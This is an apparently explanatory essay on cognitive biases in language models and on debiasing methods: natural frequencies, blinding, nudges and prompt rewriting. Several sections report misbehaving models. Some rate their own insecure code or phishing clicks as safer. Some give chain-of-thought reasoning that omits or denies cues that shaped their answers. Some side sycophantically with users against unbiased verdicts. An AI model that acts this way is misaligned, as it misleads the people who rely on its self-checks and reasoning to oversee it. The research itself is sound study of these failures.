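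blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Fourteen open models without reasoning training recovered from errors in their own replies 64.5 percent less often, on average, than from the same errors in the user's message. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28 of them in its own reply.

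Planted errors probably exaggerate the problem. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4 to 11 percent. So most real errors went unnoticed whether they were presented as the model's own or as someone else's, perhaps because the models did not know the right answer. These were also errors of calculation, logic and fact, which may be easier to recognize than a bias.

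The human explanation does not seem to apply here. Tsui found that ordinary fine-tuning data almost never shows a writer stopping to correct a mistake, so models have few examples to learn from. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 percent on average. The models could therefore correct many of these errors, but did not do so on their own.

### Rating one's own actions

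Many companies let a model check its own work, such as code it has just written. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate how safe or correct various actions were. The action was either presented by the user in a fresh conversation or included in the model's own turn, where the model rated it in that turn or in a follow-up. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn. In an earlier report of this work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, researchers forced models to click a phishing link, and the models rated the click as 20 percent less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

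The leniency was greatest for bad work. Researchers can measure a rater's skill by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen working piece of code above a randomly chosen failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own code, this probability was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one reply. For Claude Sonnet 4, the probability stayed at 0.99 when researchers placed GPT-5's code in Claude's turn. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it was in their own turn.

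Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and often disappeared when the researchers replaced the model's turn with another model's work. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognize their own output in some way. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The tasks were simple, though, and included few cases in which a model took a seriously harmful action of its own accord.

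As in the third study by Pronin and colleagues, the same behavior looked better to whoever had produced it. A person can hardly forget having written an explanation, but a developer can copy a model's action into a new conversation, which avoids most of the model's leniency toward its own work. Developers who test a self-checking model only on other models' work will overestimate how well it checks its own.

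### Judging one's own writing

Developers also use models to decide which of two answers is better, and a model may favor its own. A high win rate does not prove this, because the model's answers may really be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore compared each judge with a panel of three other models:

self-preference = share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which the panel picks that answer

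Qwen2.5-72B showed no sign of self-preference when its answers were compared with those of a Llama model. It preferred its own answers 52.3 percent of the time, while the panel preferred them 54.5 percent of the time. Small models showed much more self-preference. The Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights scored 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the one with 14 billion. Reasoning training did not remove the bias. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version.

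Familiar style explains part of models' preference for their own answers. When another model rewrote both answers in the same style, the self-preference of one small Llama model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. *Play Favorites* (2025) found little or no self-preference in GPT, Claude and Mistral models on most measures, and found that Llama models underrated the faithfulness of their own answers compared with human raters.

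Self-preference therefore shrinks in larger models, whereas the human blind spot does not shrink with intelligence. The comparison is loose, because self-preference concerns the quality of answers and the blind spot concerns ratings of one's own character. A panel of models is also an imperfect standard for answer quality. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons, and models may prefer each other's writing. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that models were more likely than people to choose items that a language model had described.

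### Condemning others for the same judgment

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested whether models criticize others for reasoning that they use themselves. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet an experiment that Cao and colleagues had run on people in 2019. The experiment described a man and a woman at an airline, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant. Each model estimated the chance that the man was the pilot, then revised its estimate after being told that one of the two had talked to air traffic control. Both models initially rated the man as more likely to be the pilot, and updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

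After some unrelated questions, each model read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and that "Person X" had said the man was more likely to be a doctor than the woman. The model rated how intelligent, accurate, fair and just this statement was, on scales from 1 to 7. People's median ratings had been 3 or 4. GPT-4o's were 2, and Claude's were 1.

Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy. They acknowledge that a model might suspect Person X of prejudice, but reply that the model had just made an equivalent judgment in the same conversation, using the same kind of base rate.

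A more serious objection is that the models' own estimates imply that Person X is wrong. In a separate experiment about doctors and nurses, both models almost always said that no nurses perform surgery. Bayes' rule for someone who has performed surgery is:

odds of doctor to nurse = odds beforehand × (share of doctors who perform surgery ÷ share of nurses who do)

If no nurses perform surgery, the man and the woman are equally certain to be doctors, whatever the odds were beforehand, so a low rating for accuracy is consistent with the model's beliefs. The charge of hypocrisy fits people better because they thought that some nurses perform surgery, so the base rate could matter. A better test for models would use something that both doctors and nurses do, such as CPR. The existing results show that these two models judge such statements very harshly, but the results are weak evidence of a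 blind spot.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Reading a model's chain of thought may not reveal its biases, because the chain of thought need not list everything that influenced the answer. The whole prompt affects the probability of every word the model generates, so a misleading cue can change which facts the model brings up, or how much weight it gives them, without appearing in the reasoning.

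In an example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 read two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, saying the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approved the other, saying good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither response gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, Claude's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for those that mentioned a minority religion.

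Turpin and colleagues showed the same problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added cues to prompts, such as example questions whose right answers followed a positional pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues.

Later studies measured how often reasoning models acknowledge using a hint that changed their answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open models with the same six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The average rate was 53.9 percent for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with others.

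Models mention hints even less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyzed 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. In 55.4 percent of them, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8 percent it appeared in neither. The study counted keywords, so even a mention does not mean that the model acknowledged the hint's influence. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models denied seeing a hint that they had used.

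These rates are rough, as Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results spanning 12.9 percentage points. Planted hints may also differ from the influences in everyday prompts, although *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unmentioned biases with naturally worded prompts too. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, since the reasoning may have helped produce the answer but be incomplete. An incomplete account is still a problem for debiasing, because people who rely on it can't correct for an influence it omits.

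### Self-diagnosis and outside measurement

Whether asking a model to name its bias helps probably depends on when it is asked. Before answering, the model can examine the prompt as someone else's text and point out an irrelevant number or a leading phrase. Methods that rewrite the prompt after this diagnosis rely on that ability, though the model can only guess which features will affect its answer. After answering, the model has to examine its own work, which it tends to judge leniently, and its written reasoning may not contain the cause of any bias. A report of no bias at that point is very weak evidence that there is none.

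Researchers have to find such influences with paired tests unless they probe the model's internal activations. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, point out that these tests can show whether a particular decision by a model was biased, which nobody can establish for a person's decision.

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the process. One model suggested features, and another wrote versions of every application with each feature added and removed. They then looked for features that changed the tested model's decisions more often in one direction than the other, and that the tested model cited as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the changed cases. In seven models, they found unmentioned effects of gender, ethnicity, religion, language skills and writing style, mostly of 2 to 6 percentage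 points. The gender effects all favored women, and the ethnicity effects all favored minorities.

To check the method, the researchers instructed one model to secretly favor or disfavor certain features, and the method detected 34 of 40 of these biases. It measures the direction and size of a bias, which people need to correct a judgment and self-reports rarely provide. But it cannot show whether a feature is a legitimate reason for a decision. The rewritten applications may also differ in more than the intended feature, and a quality check removed 42 percent of the suggested features for this reason.

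Outside measurement can therefore detect much of what self-reports miss, but only for features that someone thinks to test. One of the models, QwQ-32B, favored Spanish-speaking applicants for a software job, although the job description did not mention languages. Earlier researchers had studied the same résumés for gender and racial bias but not reported this effect. Arcuschin and colleagues found it because a model happened to suggest varying language skills.

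## Natural frequencies and the wording of the problem

Warnings and self-critique leave the problem unchanged and require the judge to correct for a bias. Rewriting the problem can make the error less likely even if the judge never notices a bias. The best-studied rewrite replaces percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts from a single population. This reduces base-rate neglect in people, partly by simplifying the arithmetic. Current language models can already do that arithmetic, so they have little to gain from natural frequencies, but other changes in wording still affect some of them.

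### One problem in two formats

Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease. A test is positive for 90 percent of people who have it (the hit rate) and for 10 percent of people who do not (the false-positive rate). A randomly chosen person tests positive. How likely is this person to have the disease?

Bayes' rule gives the answer:

chance of being sick = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [(base rate × hit rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

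= (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ [(0.01 × 0.90) + (0.99 × 0.10)] = 0.009 ÷ 0.108 = 0.083, or 8.3 percent

The same facts can be written as counts. Of 10,000 people, 100 are sick, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 990 test positive. So 1,080 people test positive, and 90 of them, or 8.3 percent, are sick.

The first version requires a subtraction, two multiplications, an addition and a division, mostly with decimals. The second requires only an addition and a division of whole numbers, because whoever wrote the problem has already done the rest. The reader also doesn't have to use the base rate separately, since the counts already reflect how few people are sick. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, imagine a physician in a society without writing. She needs to remember only how many patients with a symptom had the disease and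 how many did not, and she can ignore the base rate.

This works only if the counts come from one population. If a researcher tests 100 sick people and 100 healthy ones, 90 of the sick and 10 of the healthy will test positive. These are counts too, but they suggest that 90 percent of people who test positive are sick, because the researcher chose a sample in which half the people were sick.

### What the format does for people

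Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student solved every problem in two versions, a week apart. Some versions gave the three figures used above. Others gave only two: the share of people who test positive and the share who test positive and are also sick (10.8 and 0.9 percent in the example). An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written work showed a valid method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

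| Format | Three figures | Two figures |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 16 | 28 |
| Natural frequencies | 46 | 50 |

Students who answered incorrectly often used a simpler calculation. Some multiplied the base rate by the hit rate, which would give 0.9 percent in the example. Others reported the hit rate, 90 percent, or subtracted the false-positive rate from it to get 80 percent. Physicians make similar mistakes. In an earlier study that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite, 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 70 to 80 percent, when the correct answer was 7.8 percent.

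A second experiment tested whether referring to groups of people was enough to help. Fifteen students worked on problems worded with either "the probability is 1%" or "1% of women". They solved 66 of 540 problems with the first wording and 60 of 540 with the second. The numbers have to change too, because percentages of a group require the same calculation as probabilities.

Later studies found lower success rates but the same pattern. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs estimated that people solve 4 percent of such problems with probabilities and 24 percent with natural frequencies. That is a large improvement for a simple change, but about three in four answers are still wrong. Gretchen Chapman and Jingjing Liu found in 2009 that, among college students, natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

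Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, describes research in which many people given a problem in counts converted them back into the percentages they had learned to use at school, and then got lost in the harder calculation.

People can also be taught to translate percentages into counts themselves. In 2001, Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some people to do this and others to put the percentages into Bayes' rule. Those who learned to translate did better right after training and retained more of what they had learned.

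### Counts or visible sets

Psychologists disagree about why natural frequencies help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offer an evolutionary explanation. People and other animals have always learned from events as they happened, one after another, while percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. The mind may therefore have procedures that work on counts but not on percentages. They compare the mind to a pocket calculator, which can multiply but gives wrong answers if someone enters binary numbers.

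Araya summarizes two findings that fit this explanation. Children in fourth to sixth grade could not solve such problems when given probabilities, but sixth-graders given natural frequencies did as well as adults given probabilities. People also reason better about whole objects they can count than about parts or views of objects.

The rival explanation is that counts make it easy to see how the sets nest. The 90 sick people with positive results are part of the 1,080 people with positive results, whereas "90 percent" does not show what it is a percentage of. If so, anything that reveals the nesting should help, even without counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's own results offer some support, since reducing three percentages to two raised success from 16 to 28 percent. One of their participants also solved a problem with percentages by drawing a beam, cutting off a piece for the base rate, and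 comparing smaller pieces of the two parts.

In 2001, Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez tested the point more directly. They described a single person's "chances" in whole numbers, nested the way counts are, and people did about as well as with natural frequencies. Defenders of the evolutionary account replied that such chances are just natural frequencies with a different label. The dispute is hard to settle because wording that makes the nested sets clear usually simplifies the arithmetic too.

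The evolutionary account gives no reason to expect natural frequencies to help a language model, which has no evolved ability to count events. If natural frequencies work by simplifying the arithmetic, they should help only a model that makes arithmetic errors. If they work by making the sets visible, they should help any reasoner that confuses the share of sick people who test positive with the share of positive results that belong to sick people, however well it calculates.

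### Models given both formats

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, November 2026) includes a direct comparison of the formats. Jhang wrote new scenarios and combined each with base rates of 1, 10 and 30 percent and with two tests of different accuracy. One test has the same hit and false-positive rates as the example above, so its correct answers are 8.3, 50 and 79.4 percent. Every problem had two versions, one in percentages and one in counts out of 10,000. Jhang gave the problems to six model set-ups: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high effort, and the open models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B.

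Jhang measured base-rate neglect with a slope. By Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies the odds of being sick by the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 9 in the example:

- At a base rate of 1 percent, the odds go from 1:99 to 9:99, or 8.3 percent.
- At a base rate of 10 percent, they go from 1:9 to 9:9, or 50 percent.

The multiplier stays the same, so the logarithm of the final odds should rise by exactly as much as the logarithm of the initial odds, which makes the correct slope 1. A judge who ignored the base rate would give the same answer every time and have a slope of 0. Because a judge who always doubled the correct odds would still have a slope of 1, Jhang also measured the average distance from the right answer.

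All six set-ups had slopes between 1.000 and 1.002 in both formats, and their average error with percentages was at most 0.022 percentage points. The least accurate was Qwen3-8B, a small model that ran with its reasoning mode off, though it could write out its work before the final answer. Jhang had already dropped the planned hypothesis tests because every answer in a preliminary round was within one point of correct. Answers to the percentage version were too accurate for the count version to improve. The experiment therefore shows that these models don't need natural frequencies for clearly stated problems, but not whether the format would help a model that struggles.

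Qwen3-8B did struggle in one of Jhang's follow-up experiments, which put the figures into short stories and asked for a single estimate, again with the model's reasoning mode off. Its answers missed by an average of 37 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Across several ways of asking for the answer, 14 of its 32 responses on that scale repeated a percentage from the story, much as some people report the hit rate. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b missed by less than one point. The experiment introduced the stories and the request for a single estimate together, so either may explain Qwen's much larger error.

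In another experiment, Jhang isolated the effect of written work by testing four models with reasoning switched off. Their average error was 5.05 points when they answered directly and 0.76 points when they were asked to write out the arithmetic. A less precise instruction was to give a starting point based on the background rate, then a shift for the evidence, then a final estimate. This lowered the average error of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 from 24 to 17 points but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 16 to 25. The instruction didn't specify how far to adjust for the evidence, which is also the weakness of warnings about anchoring.

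Jhang also compared percentages and counts in four models that had more trouble with the problems. With a response scale from 0 to 100, 31 percent of responses repeated a number from the question when the question used percentages, and 5 percent did when it used counts. A count such as 990 can't be an answer on that scale, so the models had fewer numbers to copy, and the difference doesn't necessarily mean that counts improved their reasoning.

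### Models asked to translate

Instead of rewriting the question, a user can ask the model to use natural frequencies. Araya tried this in February 2025 with a children's puzzle about a hidden card. The card is next to a cat 90 percent of the time. The cat lies 20 percent of the time when the card is next to it and 10 percent of the time when the card is elsewhere. The cat says that the card is not next to it. In 100 cases, the cat would say this 18 times when the card is next to it and 9 times when the card is elsewhere, so the card is next to the cat in 18 of those 27 cases.

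None of the three models that Araya tested used counts unless asked. When the prompt recommended Gigerenzer's natural frequencies by name, they responded differently:

- **Gemini 2.0 Flash** wrote about "100 scenarios" but otherwise kept the percentages and argued in general terms. It chose the right place for an invalid reason.
- **DeepSeek-R1** wrote more than 7,000 words, announced several times that it would use counts, and kept returning to percentages. It chose the right place but put the probability at 50 percent, when it should have been 67.
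- **OpenAI's o3-mini** solved the problem with Bayes' rule and then again with counts, correctly both times.

In a further prompt, the models had to represent each case as a plastic block. DeepSeek solved the problem with Bayes' rule and then correctly counted 18 and 9 blocks. Gemini found the 18 blocks but overlooked the 9.

Araya compares this behavior to people's habit of turning counts back into percentages, and calls it a bias or even a phobia. The comparison fits DeepSeek's detours, but a model that prefers Bayes' rule and applies it correctly has made no error. Araya's main concern was teaching, where an explanation in counts is better for children even if the model doesn't need it. The evidence is thin, with one puzzle, mostly one run per prompt, and models that are now far behind the best. It does show that a model can use the vocabulary of a method without carrying out its steps.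 Anyone who relies on such a prompt should check that the counts appear in the calculation and add up.

### Replacing suggestive words

In some problems, the wording misleads more than the numbers do. The Linda problem gives no probabilities or counts, only a description that makes the wrong answer attractive. Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, tried to remove that attraction by replacing suggestive words with meaningless strings. Their problem describes a woman with long hair and a colorful coat reading in a café, and asks whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. In the altered version, X has a "cdf14", and the choice is between "X is b321" and "X is b321 who 4l5i". A model that knows the rule from the Linda problem can still apply it to these strings.

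With the original wording, four models of the time gave no correct answers in 80 attempts, although in 19 of them Gemini declined to choose. With the strings, the models gave 14 correct answers in 40 attempts, and 13 in 40 when the prompt also included neutral descriptions such as "a hobby".

Results within these totals differed widely between models. GPT-4 was right 10 times out of 10 with the neutral descriptions but only once without them, while Gemini went from 0 to 10. Llama 2 was never right. A coin toss would have been right half the time, so the strings removed one source of error without making the models follow the rule. Gemini's explanation for one wrong choice was that the extra string suggested a more specific detail, which made the option more likely.

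The strings were more useful in a task that required counting. Two models had to find every combination of traits that at least two of four animals shared. Of the 235 combinations, GPT-4o found 213 with the real words and 225 with strings, while Llama 3.1 found 194 with the real words and 230 with strings. But Llama also listed more combinations that were not in the data.

The method has two practical drawbacks even where it works. Chadimová and colleagues chose which words to replace partly by looking at the models' wrong answers, so the user must already know where the bias lies. Replacing words with strings also removes information that an ordinary question may need. Reasoning models soon offered an alternative. With the original wording, o3-mini answered correctly 6 times out of 10, and a reasoning version of Gemini 2 Flash was correct every time.

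### Side-by-side statements in newer models

Jhang's study also tests newer models on the conjunction fallacy, without hiding any words. One character sketch describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and writes down every bird he sees. The models estimated the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and the probability that he both drives one and belongs to a birdwatching club. They judged the two statements either in separate conversations or together. The table gives the average probability of the combined statement minus that of its less fitting part, in percentage points. A positive number means the models committed the fallacy on average.

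| Model | Separate conversations | Together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.6 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | −2.8 |

On average, the two open models made a clear error when given the statements separately and none when given them together. The nested-sets account would predict this, because presenting the statements together shows that one group lies inside the other. The change was more complete than human results would suggest, since most of Tversky and Kahneman's students rated the feminist bank teller as more probable even when they saw both statements. But averages can hide individual errors, and there were only 20 sketches.

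gpt-oss-120b is especially informative because it was almost perfect on the disease problems. Its error about people like Tomasz therefore did not come from weak arithmetic. The sketch gives it nothing to calculate, and in a separate conversation it has no reason to think about the larger group of truck drivers.

### Wording and number format compared

For models that can write out a calculation, how a problem presents its sets now seems to matter more than whether it uses percentages or counts. Some effects of wording also disappear once a model calculates. In another of Jhang's experiments, four models answered questions that gave the same facts in positive or negative terms. Their direct answers to the two wordings differed by 9.2 points on average, and Google's Gemma 4 accounted for nearly all of the error. When Jhang asked the models to write out the arithmetic, the difference fell to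 zero.

Natural frequencies may still help a model that has to answer immediately, without written work, as they help people. To test this, researchers would need to present the same stories in both formats and keep the answers too short for calculation. For models that can write out their work, the harder part of an everyday question is finding the right numbers. A patient who asks a chatbot what a positive test means may mention the test's accuracy but not how common the disease is, and neither format helps without that base rate.

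## Changing the decision environment

Replacing percentages with counts changes the information people see without trying to change how they think. Organizations use the same strategy when they hide job applicants' names, set defaults for employees who never fill in a form, or require surgeons to use a checklist. In each case, the person who sets up the decision is responsible for correcting the bias. The strategy suits language models especially well because a developer can show one copy of a model all the facts and another copy everything except the biasing detail.

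### Blinding, checklists and defaults for people

Blinding means keeping biasing information from the judge. Orchestras do this when they audition players behind a screen, and teachers do it when they grade papers without names. It has to happen before the judge learns the information, because people are poor at ignoring what they already know, as the experiments on hindsight bias showed.

When hiding information is impractical, a structured comparison may help. Fasolo and colleagues describe an experiment in which recruiters assessed job candidates either one at a time or in groups. Seeing candidates together helped recruiters focus on each person's performance. Separate assessment made gender more noticeable, although gender did not predict future performance.

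People using a checklist confirm each step or criterion in turn. This mainly prevents omissions, which are common when people are tired or under stress. Soll and colleagues give the example of emergency physicians, who remember "ABC" so that they check the airway first, then breathing, then circulation. A checklist makes sure a doctor considers a test result, but the doctor may still misjudge what it means.

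A default is the option that takes effect unless someone chooses another. Soll and colleagues report that automatic enrollment in a retirement plan, with the right to leave, raised participation by as much as 37 percentage points. But defaults can do worse than the alternatives. In one trial with patients overdue for a colonoscopy, some received an appointment that they had to call to change, and 63 percent had the procedure. Others received a reminder suggesting that they call to schedule an appointment, and 85 percent had the procedure.

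A default also helps only if the person who sets it knows which option is better. Automatic enrollment that suits most employees may harm one who urgently needs to pay off debt.

### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are a type of nudge, a change in the environment that steers people's choices without removing options or significantly changing their cost. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies with about 2.1 million participants and reported an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, or 0.43 in the version that critics later analyzed.

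This average is probably much too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies of nudges that worked than of nudges that failed. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) estimated an average of 0.04 after correcting for this, or 0.11 when using only the most precise result from each study. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and got averages from −0.01 to 0.08.

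The corrections affected some nudges more than others. Maier and colleagues found evidence against any average effect for nudges that only change the information people see. Their evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change how options are arranged, including defaults. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults among the few nudges they would expect to have large and consistent effects.

Another way to avoid publication bias is to count every trial, published or not. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes how DellaVigna and Linos did this with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two organizations that test nudges for governments. The nudges raised take-up of the intended behavior by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The smaller figure, which is still well above zero, is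 a better guide to what a government can expect.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the near-zero averages. Ninety-one percent of the published effects are positive. The corrections used by Maier and Szaszi assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, so an average near zero implies many unpublished harmful nudges. Perhaps few such nudges exist, and most nudges do almost nothing while some work well. Replication Index estimates that the positive results average 0.37 after correction, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

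The objection is correct that a near-zero average does not show that every nudge fails. But 0.37 is too optimistic as a forecast for a new nudge, because someone planning one does not know in advance that its effect will be positive. Many of the studies also measure behavior, such as how much people eat, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone's judgment became more accurate.

A default may not influence a language model the way it influences a person. *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asked four models to pick one of four students for a research lab. Some prompts added that the model had already worked with one of the students during a summer internship. People tend to stay with what they have, but all the models except GPT-4 picked the familiar student less often than they did without the added sentence. An earlier internship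 is a weak version of a default, because no student is picked automatically if the model does not choose, but the result is still a reason to test defaults on models before relying on them.

### Telling a model to answer as if it did not know

Blinding carries over to models more directly. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, by Brian Christian and Matan Mazor (January 2026), compares real blinding with instructions to imitate it. The experiments used GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

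Christian and Mazor adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions from an existing collection, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. "Yes" always favored the person concerned. They wrote each decision for a man and a woman who were Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, which made 520 prompts. Another 65 blinded prompts left out race and gender and used "they". The answers to these served as the standard.

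The collection needed rebuilding because its wording varied with race and gender. For example, it described a 60-year-old military recruit as "elderly" if she was white and "young" if she was Black, so any difference in the answers could have come from those words. In the new prompts, only race, gender and the matching grammar changed.

The study measures answers in logits:

logit = natural logarithm of (probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")

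A logit of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. A shift of 1.34 logits would take an evenly balanced answer to 79 percent "yes", and a shift of 3.85 would take it to 98 percent. The same shifts matter less near certainty. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent is a shift of 2.3 logits, but the decision is practically the same. The figures therefore measure how far a model's leaning moved, not how many decisions changed.

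The table gives the average distance from the blinded answer, regardless of direction.

| What the model read | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Full version, then a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

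Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and asking the models to answer as if they did not know moved them furthest. The instructions also reduced the average differences between groups, though both models still favored Black people. Both results can occur because an instruction can shift the answers for all groups together. Qwen became much more inclined to say "yes" to everyone when asked what it would have decided without knowing. Part of such a shift may come from the extra wording itself. Adding the same wording to the blinded prompts would show how much.

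Some individual biases reversed. With no instruction, GPT-4.1 favored male applicants by 0.67 logits in a scholarship decision. When instructed to estimate what it would decide if it didn't know their gender, it favored female applicants by 1.95 logits.

The last row of the table shows that a redacted text is not enough if the model has already read the original. The researchers placed a correctly redacted version in the conversation and told the model to consider only that version. The differences between groups were no longer statistically significant, but the answers were still far from the blinded answers.

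We could have predicted from human research that the models would fail to imitate ignorance, but not how far their answers would move. People told to disregard an outcome usually stay too close to it, while these models often ended up further from their blinded answers than they were without the instruction.

### Letting a model consult a blinded copy

A model that has seen an applicant's photograph can ask for an opinion from a copy of itself that has not. This comes close to consulting an earlier self, which a person cannot do. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sent a prompt of the model's choosing to a fresh copy and returned the copy's answer.

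The models rarely used the tool unless an instruction gave them a reason to. When the prompt included race and gender but no instruction about bias, Qwen never used it and GPT-4.1 used it 3 percent of the time. Telling the models to ignore race and gender raised these rates to 30 percent for Qwen and 24 percent for GPT-4.1. Asking what they would have decided without knowing race and gender raised them to 8 and 35 percent. "Do not discriminate" had almost no effect, perhaps because it does not mention setting information aside.

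The models also made mistakes when they wrote the prompt for the copy. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but when told to ignore them, it left in "he" or "she" a third of the time. Qwen left in these pronouns 78 percent of the time. Sometimes a model sent the facts without the question, even though the copy couldn't read the earlier conversation.

To test whether models would accept a properly blinded answer, Christian and Mazor wrote the redacted prompts themselves and showed each model how a copy of itself had answered them. Both models nearly always followed the copy's answer. Under all three instructions, their answers were closer to the blinded standard than with no instruction and no copy, and no group had a significant advantage.

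This is strong evidence that models will use a blinded answer if someone supplies it, but much weaker evidence that they can blind themselves. A developer who trusts the blinded answer could use it directly, which would prevent the first copy from overriding it but also from catching a mistake in the redaction.

### Hiding which side the user is on

Sycophancy can also be treated as a failure to ignore information, in this case the user's position. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing about dirty dishes. Every prompt contained both people's accounts in full, one labeled as the user's side and the other as "their side". They used every combination of labels and account order, which made 240 prompts, and averaged the results over the two orders.

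Qwen's support for the same position was 16.1 logits higher when the user held it than when the other person did, and GPT-4.1's was 9.3 logits higher. A 16-logit swing is enough to move a model from 99.9 percent against a position to 99.9 percent for it. Qwen sided with the user more in every dispute, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a few.

Instructions left Qwen's bias above 11 logits. Two of the instructions reduced GPT-4.1's bias to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits, but telling it not to be sycophantic gave it a bias of 5.9 logits against the user. A developer who checked only whether the model had stopped flattering users might miss this overcorrection.

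The blinded copies read the same accounts under labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". Both models mostly accepted the copies' verdicts. Their sycophancy fell well below the level any instruction had achieved, but it did not disappear. Qwen accepted 94 percent of verdicts that favored the user and 89 percent of those that did not. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 83 and 76 percent. The models did poorly when left to use the tool themselves. Qwen almost never called a copy, and GPT-4.1 often sent too little information.

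Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had an unbiased verdict and sided with the user anyway. The visible overrides are useful to anyone checking the model, but they are weak evidence of intent. GPT-4.1 also rejected 17 percent of the verdicts that favored the user, so most of its overrides need an explanation other than sycophancy. It may have rejected unfavorable verdicts more often because the user's label made them seem less convincing, which is also how an unintended bias would work.

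### Rewriting the prompt

In these experiments, the researchers knew what to remove, but in prompt rewriting a model has to decide. Echterhoff and colleagues introduced one such method, self-help, in a 2024 test collection called BiasBuster. The model is asked to rewrite the original prompt so that it would not bias a reviewer, and then answers the rewritten prompt.

The method worked best for GPT-4 on framing. GPT-4 admitted 37.5 percent of students when asked whether to admit them and 78 percent when asked whether to reject them. Rewriting the prompts brought the rates to 27 and 28 percent. With a general warning about cognitive bias instead, the gap was 47 points.

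Weaker models edited prompts less reliably. GPT-3.5 was supposed to remove students' gender from a question about their math ability, but the number of prompts containing that information fell by only 9 percent. The gap between its ratings of women and men grew from 8.5 to 15 points.

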